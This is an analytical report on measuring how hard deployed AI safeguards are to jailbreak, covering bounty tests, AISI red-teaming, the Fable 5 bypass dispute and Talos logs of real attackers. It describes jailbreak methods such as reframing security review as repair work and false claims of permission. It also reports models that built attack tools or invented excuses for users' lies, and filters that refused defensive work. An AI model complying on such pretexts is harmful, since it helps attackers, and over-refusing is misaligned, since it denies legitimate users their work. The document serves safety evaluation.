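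A more useful test would measure the effort needed for each successful attack. *TRACE* proposes dividing the average effort per request by the success rate, then comparing the result with the undefended model's. Suppose that without a defence, attackers make an average of four attempts per request and succeed on 80% of requests. They need five attempts per success. If a defence raises the average to eight attempts and lowers the success rate to 40%, they need 20 attempts per success, four times as many.

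The average effort needed to break a defence is less reassuring when one person can find a working prompt and share it. Bayoumi and colleagues took prompts that had beaten a defended Qwen model and tried each once on Llama behind the same defence, where only 7% worked. That limits copying between models, but other attackers could still reuse the prompts on the model they were written for.

The objection is strongest where a service can notice the attempts. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks of classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack took months to develop, and AISI tested it against OpenAI's classifier using accounts that were exempt from banning. It drew so many flags that a standard account would probably have been banned. The paper recommended that developers look for suspicious patterns across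 many requests, such as repeated flags on one account, as well as judging each request alone.

Counting flags can work much better than acting on a single one. In the earlier example, the attacker had 50 vulnerable requests out of 100. If the service flags every failed attempt and suspends an account after three flags, an attacker who opens a new account for each request succeeds on about 24 instead of 45. If the filter also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests, an honest user who sends 30 requests has about a 3% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a four-in-a-million chance of the three that would suspend the account.

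In practice, some users trigger false flags much more often than others. A toxicologist may trigger the filter every day, so automatic suspension would most affect the people with the best reasons to ask. A service can have someone review such accounts before suspending them, or verify the user's profession. Attackers can also divide their attempts among many accounts, in which case the service has to link the accounts by payment details, timing or similar wording. If people download a model and run it themselves, the developer has no account to suspend and never sees the attempts.

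## Tests by people paid to break the defence

Most of the adaptive attackers described so far were programs, which use only the search methods their designers gave them. People can think of new kinds of attack, so developers also run bounty tests, in which they pay outsiders to break a defence and report how they did it.

### How a bounty test works

Anthropic has published unusually full details of the bounty tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. For the 2025 test, Sharma and colleagues recruited people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. About 800 people applied, and a Claude model scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics. The researchers invited 405 people and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

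All participants received the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a description of how the defence was built. They had to find a single method that got detailed answers to all ten. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions it answered. For most of the test, they could resubmit a report once after learning which of its answers had passed.

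To grade the answers, the researchers needed to know what a harmful one would contain. They put each question to an unguarded model, trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and had a language model list the details that the unguarded model's answers shared. This list was the rubric, and an answer passed if it contained at least half as many of the details as the unguarded model's answers did on average. If the bakery offered a bounty for its lemon cake recipe, the rubric might have 12 entries, such as the weight of the butter and the oven temperature. If the unguarded model's answers contained ten of these on average, an answer would need at least five to pass.

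A low pass mark makes the test harder for the defence, but this one also let answers of little use pass. Some participants asked a vaguer, more innocent version of the question. Others got answers so long that they included enough of the expected details. One answer described a general process for making a harmless product but still scored 8 out of 12, against 10 for an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the best reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the rubric rather than in the classifiers. The examples they print support this, though they were judging their own system.

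The researchers estimated the hours worked from usage logs. They divided time into short blocks, counted the blocks in which each person sent a query, and multiplied by the length of a block. They chose the block length that gave estimates closest to the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic describes the test as "over 3,000 hours". If participants overstated their hours in the survey, the true total is lower.

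### The 2025 tests

None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had passing answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant had passing answers to six across all of their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

One report at first seemed to contain answers to all ten questions. The researchers did not count it because it succeeded through a software error, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding it makes sense in a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have got the answers.

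A more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that strict leaves attackers few openings, so its success is weak evidence about any system people would be willing to use.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated what the result might mean for someone attempting a long process. They treated their best participant's score of six out of ten as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They present this only as an illustration. It leaves out the main danger, a universal jailbreak, which works on most of the steps at once, so the successes would not be independent.

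In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people took part. The 339 who got past at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it in total and held more than 300,000 chats. In the last two days, four participants became the first to get past all eight, and they shared $55,000. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question.

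The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have retrained them or investigated users who kept triggering them. The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question, but Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

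In an automated test, the updated classifiers had cut the success rate of some 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% was high partly because the researchers had thrown out prompts that failed even on an unguarded model. No single way of altering the prompts got answers to all ten of the test's questions, which suggested that the classifiers would stop universal jailbreaks, but people then found one within a week.

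The two results are compatible because the automated test was static, while the people in the demonstration could adapt their attacks. They averaged almost 900 chats each, so they could refine even a method that rarely worked at first.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the prompts from the first bounty on different versions of the system. About 16% got a passing answer from the unguarded model and 14% from the version with refusal training. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The researchers think the figure for the unguarded model was low because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the filters that answers to most of them would no longer meet the rubric.

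### Four designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues report bounty tests of four later systems, beginning with their own version of the 2025 design. The tests used eight questions and offered top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The researchers recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got passing answers to more than five questions.

| System | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Live traffic refused |
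|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

All four systems refused a far smaller share of traffic than the 2025 prototype, so these results apply to systems that people could use. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own account. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and did not produce answers to all eight questions.

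The drop from 13 vulnerabilities to two is less impressive than it looks, because the exchange classifier faced only a third as many queries. Suppose the two designs were equally easy to break. Each of the 15 vulnerabilities would then have had a chance of 226/(695 + 226), or 24.5%, of turning up in the exchange classifier's test, which would make 3.7 on average. The probability of two or fewer is

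Σ C(15, k) × 0.245^k × 0.755^(15−k) ≈ 0.25, for k = 0 to 2

A gap at least this large in the new design's favour would therefore arise by chance a quarter of the time. The same calculation gives about 0.11 for the cascade and 0.15 for the production system, each compared with the separate classifiers. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, for which it gives about 0.045. That is moderate evidence that the newer systems are harder to break, but it can't show which is strongest.

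Even that calculation is generous, because it treats every query as a separate chance of success. One skilled person may find several vulnerabilities, so a few such people joining or leaving could change the totals. Participants can also send queries by script. The production test averaged about 114 queries an hour, and more scripted queries would lower the vulnerability rate even if the defence stayed the same.

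Anthropic also changed the rules between tests. For the last two systems, it gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, replaced four of the eight target questions and raised the top reward. The samples probably made the attackers more effective, in which case the newer systems are better than the table suggests. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so someone whose attack answered six of the eight had less reason to report it, although it would have counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

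No attack in the cascade's bounty test got the system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. AISI says Anthropic has also confirmed that AISI's automated attack of February 2026 would have met the bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

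### What a jailbreak costs the model

A disguise that gets an attacker past the classifiers may also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4 using a four-option science test, on which guessing would score about 25%. The model scored 32.3% with one disguise, little better than guessing, and 49% with the other, which preserved about half of its usual advantage over guessing.

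Early work suggested that the loss of usefulness caused by jailbreaks would be a lasting protection. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks made a model up to 91% less useful, and that more capable models lost at least as much as weaker ones.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite a year later, with jailbreaks reducing accuracy much less in the more capable Claude models. Most of their 28 jailbreaks came from bounty participants and expert red-teamers, and 19 of them put the request and answer into a cipher. Much of the loss in weaker models came from failing to decode the question. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the one that scored best, since a determined attacker would also look for the best wording. AISI's automated attack reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, by only 2%.

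They therefore advise developers not to rely on this loss in a safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to release. The loss may still matter in longer tasks. In a preliminary trial on a task where the model had to act as an agent, jailbreaks cut the performance of an unguarded version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the safeguards of the leading AI companies by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated in December 2025 that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Two months later, AISI again reported that it had broken the safeguards of every model it tested.

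Some systems have become harder to break. The Trends Report compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

That 40-fold increase shows what a developer can achieve, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The UK AI Security Institute also found that some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Protection can be just as uneven within one model. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking a model took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

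More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public attack contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. The institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

Malicious cybersecurity requests have been harder to block than biological ones. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, which worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version.

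OpenAI then tested the next model far more heavily. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes work by internal experts and outside testers, plus an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours. According to the security vendor Penligent, the card also states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

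### Whose hours, and what an empty result means

AISI's seven hours and Anthropic's thousands of hours measure different things. Anthropic's figure adds up the time of many people, most of whom did not spend long on the problem. The 183 active participants in the first bounty averaged about 26 hours each, and the 339 in the demonstration about 11. The one complete attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A test could therefore total thousands of hours without anyone working long enough to find an attack like that. AISI's figure covers only the time its testers spent on one model, not their years of earlier practice.

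The people who join a bounty also differ from those a developer most wants to stop. Anthropic selected applicants partly for their ethics, and participants agreed to hand over what they found. Some skilled jailbreakers may prefer to keep their methods to themselves. In the 2025 test, participants received full payment for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had no financial reason to look for a more powerful method. Later tests added a small bonus for more detailed answers. A would-be poisoner probably has less skill than these volunteers, and has no description of the system or list of passing answers to work from. The bounty is most informative about people like this, and much less informative about a well-funded group with its own experts.

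Even for attackers like the volunteers, finding nothing leaves a lot of room for doubt. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

The chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours falls below 5% only if the rate r is more than about one per 1,600 hours. The first bounty can therefore rule out a higher rate but not a lower one. The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been equally easy to break, the first bounty would still have had a 28% chance of finding none.

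Effort can also be reported in money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, built a program that combines known jailbreak techniques and ran it on four leading models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI found such methods for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of less than $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

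A price is easier to compare between models than hours worked by different people, but it still depends on the attacker's tools. FAR.AI calls its result for the two strongest models "not a certificate of safety", and the history of GPT-5.6 supports that caution. AISI's experts broke that model's cyber safeguards in every round before launch. OpenAI had blocked those particular attacks by the time FAR.AI published its results, so the two findings don't conflict. But a search limited to known techniques could easily miss a new attack invented by an expert.

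## What deployed systems show

A bounty test lasts a few weeks and involves a few hundred volunteers, while a filter on a public chat service screens messages from millions of people, nearly all of whom want something harmless. Live traffic is therefore the best place to measure false refusals. Successful attacks are hard to count there because real attackers don't report them.

### False refusals in live traffic

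Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system refused 0.05% of live traffic, and compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers. The two figures count different things, so they don't establish a drop of almost 90%.

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and found that they raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.55 points. Those classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same methods to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the false-refusal rate was about 1.74%.

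The 0.05% figure is a share of queries, not conversations. It comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real messages to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded the results without acting on them. If every conversation had ten queries and the flags fell at random, flagging 0.05% of queries would affect about 0.5% of conversations, more than the 2025 figure. Flags probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make that share smaller.

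A fairer comparison is with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design, which they also tested on live traffic. It refused 0.073% of that traffic, so the production system cut refusals by about a third.

Even a very low refusal rate can mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose a million exchanges include 20 harmful ones, and the filter catches 19 of them. If it flags 0.38% of all exchanges, it raises 3,800 flags, and 0.5% of those are correct. If it flags 0.05%, it raises 500 flags, and 3.8% are correct. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

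π × c / f

where π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, c is the share of harmful exchanges the filter catches, and f is the share of all exchanges it flags. For half of its flags to be correct, this filter could flag only 38 exchanges in a million.

A developer who suspended every flagged user would therefore mostly suspend innocent people. The figure of 20 harmful exchanges is invented, though, and the result depends heavily on it. With 200 harmful exchanges and 190 caught, 38% of the 500 flags would be correct. Developers can estimate the share of correct flags by having people read a sample of flagged exchanges.

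### Fable 5 before and after its launch

The best-documented case of strong safeguards in public use is Claude Fable 5, partly because the US government forced it offline three days after its release. Its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. To sell a model of this class to everyone, Anthropic needed safeguards that would withhold the hacking ability. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

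Fable's test results were mostly good. Anthropic reports that outside bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent Fable single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could take 400 turns and go back a step whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable resisted it better than earlier models did, though most of the tasks were much simpler than real attacks.

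AISI's testers got further. Anthropic's launch post acknowledged that they had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, cites Fable's model card as saying that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Yet Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 12, 2026) maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be true if AISI's method worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal. AISI's few days of testing are better evidence of what an expert team could do than the bounty's 1,000 unsuccessful hours.

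Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, 2026. At launch, under 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That rate isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries, because a session may contain many queries and Fable's classifiers covered much more than weapons. For instance, they caught most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to train rival models on Fable's answers.

An average over all sessions also hides how often the most affected users get a fallback. If 3% of users work in biology or security and get one in every session, while everyone else gets one in 1% of sessions, the overall rate is about 4%. Security workers complained at once. An open letter quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* called the safeguards "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day" because Fable would not do basic defensive work.

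Fallbacks can also distort benchmark scores. Suppose Fable would get 90% of a science test right, the fallback model Opus 4.8 would get 70%, and a fifth of the questions trigger a fallback. The measured score is 86%, which is neither model's own score. The effect is larger on a biology test and close to zero on one about contract law, so comparisons between subjects could also mislead. In its own hacking tests, Anthropic had Fable block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus. Fable made no progress on those tasks, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers.

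### The bypass and the export controls

In Fable's first days on sale, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

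On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without warning.

Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department imposed export controls, the first time anyone had used such powers against an AI model. Anthropic now needed government approval to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

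### How serious the bypass was

The order gave no details of the threat, and most of the government's case comes from unnamed officials, who held that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but thought the company could easily resolve it. Another official said the order covered only Anthropic because, in the administration's view, no other company's model had passed the level of ability that Mythos had set.

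On June 12, Anthropic described the technique as narrow and said it had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. In a fuller account on June 30, it added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had given the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

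Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but helped when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, in several manual steps. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work, not a bypass. The test scripts and Anthropic's "demonstration" may be the same thing, since testing a repair often means trying the attack it should stop.

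Dozens of other security practitioners signed the open letter, which asked the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledges that most of them knew the report only at second hand, so their letter is better evidence of Fable's value to defenders than of what the bypass could do. Not all outsiders sided with the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own product as a munition.

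These accounts mostly agree that Fable declined a request and then did much of the same work when the wording changed. That makes the technique a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. They differ on whether attackers gained anything from it. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that attackers gained nothing from the particular answers in the report, since they could have got those elsewhere.

However, the comparison doesn't show what the same wording would have got from Fable on harder code. Fable's advantage over other models is that it finds flaws they miss, but the researchers tested it on known or planted flaws. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models. An official worried about a foreign intelligence service would want to see the technique fail on difficult targets before agreeing. On June 26 CNAS still described the severity as contested.

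### The return and the safety margin

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

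The 99% comes from a static test of a technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch, so it does not measure how well the classifier would do against someone who changed the wording again.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Moussouris had argued in June that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, because the blocked requests were defensive, and after Fable's return complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

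Anthropic deliberately accepts many of these false refusals as part of its safety margin. In July it published a list of what Fable's cybersecurity classifiers should block, which shows where the margin lies.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | testing a company's defences by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
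| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | allow, though the margin catches some by mistake |

The margin protects against disguises that only partly fool the classifier. Suppose dangerous requests score 0.7 or more, and a disguise lowers any request's score by 0.2. A dangerous request that scores 0.7 then drops to 0.5, which gets it past a threshold of 0.6 but not past a threshold of 0.3. At the lower threshold, the disguise helps only requests that originally scored less than 0.5, and those were probably harmless. However, the lower threshold also blocks honest users' requests that score between 0.3 and 0.6.

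Anthropic places the Amazon bypass within the margin. On this view, the classifier made a mistake, but the margin worked as intended because the bypass let through routine defensive work. No margin of practical width would stop a dangerous request disguised to look completely innocent.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

When the government acted, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

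The rating starts from separate scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Capability gain compares the jailbreak with tools that attackers already have. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0 for breadth, and a public technique gets the full score for discoverability. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with AI models, rather than hacking skill, an attacker needs.

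The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak rates 0 overall, however broad, easy and well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

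Anthropic's draft would probably have rated the Amazon bypass at or near the bottom, because by Anthropic's account the bypass added little or no capability. That rating would suit Anthropic, which had just lost its best model for more than two weeks over this argument. But CNAS independently proposed four criteria, and one of them also gives a low rating to a jailbreak that unlocks only what people can get elsewhere. Another, which Anthropic's draft lacks, is whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long task or only for a single exchange.

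Measuring a jailbreak's gain against other models can understate industry-wide harm. If every company's model can be jailbroken to the same level, no single jailbreak adds much to what attackers already have, so each rates low even though together they do a great deal of harm. A regulator concerned with the whole industry would also need a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do without any AI.

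### Narrowing the biology filter

Fable's biology safeguards, by contrast, started very broad and became narrower. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it judged that Fable could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. It chose to release the model with a crude filter and refine the filter later rather than delay the release by weeks or months.

The retrained classifier of August 7 cut biology fallbacks by 85%. Anthropic expected the change to help mainly healthcare workers and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

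The 85% drop in fallbacks is not an exact measure of the drop in false refusals, since the old classifier might have been right to stop some of the requests that now get through. Anthropic's tests could also miss a slight loss of resistance to jailbreaks, which would show up only when someone exploited it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, again describes two versions of one model, with extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity in the public version.

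### What real attackers typed

Much of the argument over Fable concerned what skilled researchers could do. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published evidence about ordinary criminals. It had collected prompt histories and other files that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. The files came from machines running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

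Talos found that users most often claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some said they owned the equipment they were targeting, and others called the work a security competition or a bug bounty. A few hid the full scope of a suspicious job from the model by splitting it across several sessions or describing it in neutral terms. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. It reports that most of these users got the help they wanted, and that the problem was not specific to one model or platform.

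One user with little understanding of programming asked for a tool that floods a target with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network. The model questioned the story, then built the tool. It began to object only later, when the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. It kept objecting, but the user already had the basic software. Refusing late in a conversation does much less to prevent harm when earlier answers have already given the user most of the help they needed.

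Another user was sending bulk email to millions of addresses. The model first described the plan as close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. The user then claimed that the addresses came from their own old service. The model accepted this without evidence, reversed its judgement and invented an explanation for file names that contradicted the claim.

Most laboratory tests use disguises that hide what is being requested, whereas a user who falsely claims permission often states the request plainly and lies about who they are. A better classifier can learn to detect a disguise, but it cannot tell from the text whether a stranger owns a server. This weakness mainly affects requests that would be acceptable from the right person. No claim of ownership would justify instructions for a nerve agent, so the logs provide little evidence of how well filters protect against chemical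 or biological weapons.

The sample is also far from random. It includes only people careless enough to expose their files, who may be less skilled than other attackers. It probably favours successful attacks, since someone whom a model refused at once would have left little to find. The logs show that simple lies often worked in 2026, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate for attackers in general. They also don't test Fable's approach of blocking high-risk security work whatever reason the user gives. That rule removes the benefit of lying about permission, but it also blocks professionals who are telling the truth.

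### Checking the user instead of the request

Developers can serve those professionals by verifying who they are and relaxing the filters for them. Anthropic does this in cybersecurity with Mythos 5. In biology, its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards.

Verification can also make the filters on everyone else more useful. In the earlier example, 19 of 500 flags (3.8%) were correct. If 300 of the false flags came from professionals who then moved to a verified service, 19 of the remaining 200 (9.5%) would be correct. The developer could then investigate each flag more thoroughly, or lower the flagging threshold without causing more false refusals in total than before.

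Verified accounts get a model with fewer safeguards, so an attacker can steal one instead of finding wording that gets past the safeguards. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some of the attackers in the Talos files seemed to be using stolen company accounts. Verified accounts therefore need closer monitoring than ordinary ones.

Restricting access also requires someone to decide who qualifies. Herrera and Nolan describe a dispute over Mythos that began before Fable's launch. The US government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The dispute damaged officials'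 trust in Anthropic shortly before they had to judge the Amazon report.

### Successes that nobody detects

A developer can count the requests its filters block, but the harmful requests they miss are classed as ordinary traffic. In the example of a million exchanges, a filter that catches 19 of 20 harmful ones flags 500 exchanges, 481 of them wrongly. If attackers then discover a jailbreak and the filter catches only 9 of the 20, it flags 490. Random variation alone would typically move the total by about 22 in either direction, so nobody would notice the drop.

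Reading unflagged exchanges wouldn't help much either. The nearly one million exchanges that the filter passed now include 11 harmful ones. If staff read 10,000 of these exchanges at random, they would have about a 10% chance of coming across even one harmful one. They would also have to recognise it, even though its author had disguised it.

Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread across many requests. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the company can search the previous month's traffic for other people who used it. These targeted searches work only for techniques that somebody has already discovered, and Anthropic deletes nearly all of the data after 30 days.

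Counting blocked requests can also exaggerate how much harm a filter prevents. Talos watched one attacker switch from a model that refused to an uncensored one, which completed the task. The refusal would look like a prevented harm in the first developer's records. A filter does more good when the model it guards can do things that no freely available model can, as Anthropic says is the case for Fable.

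Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that nobody had disclosed to it a worrying jailbreak of Fable that led to a harmful result. Fable had been on the market for only three days, so this was weak evidence. It would stay weak for longer than one might expect, because criminals with a working method have every reason to keep quiet. Talos learned of its cases only because the attackers had left their own files exposed.
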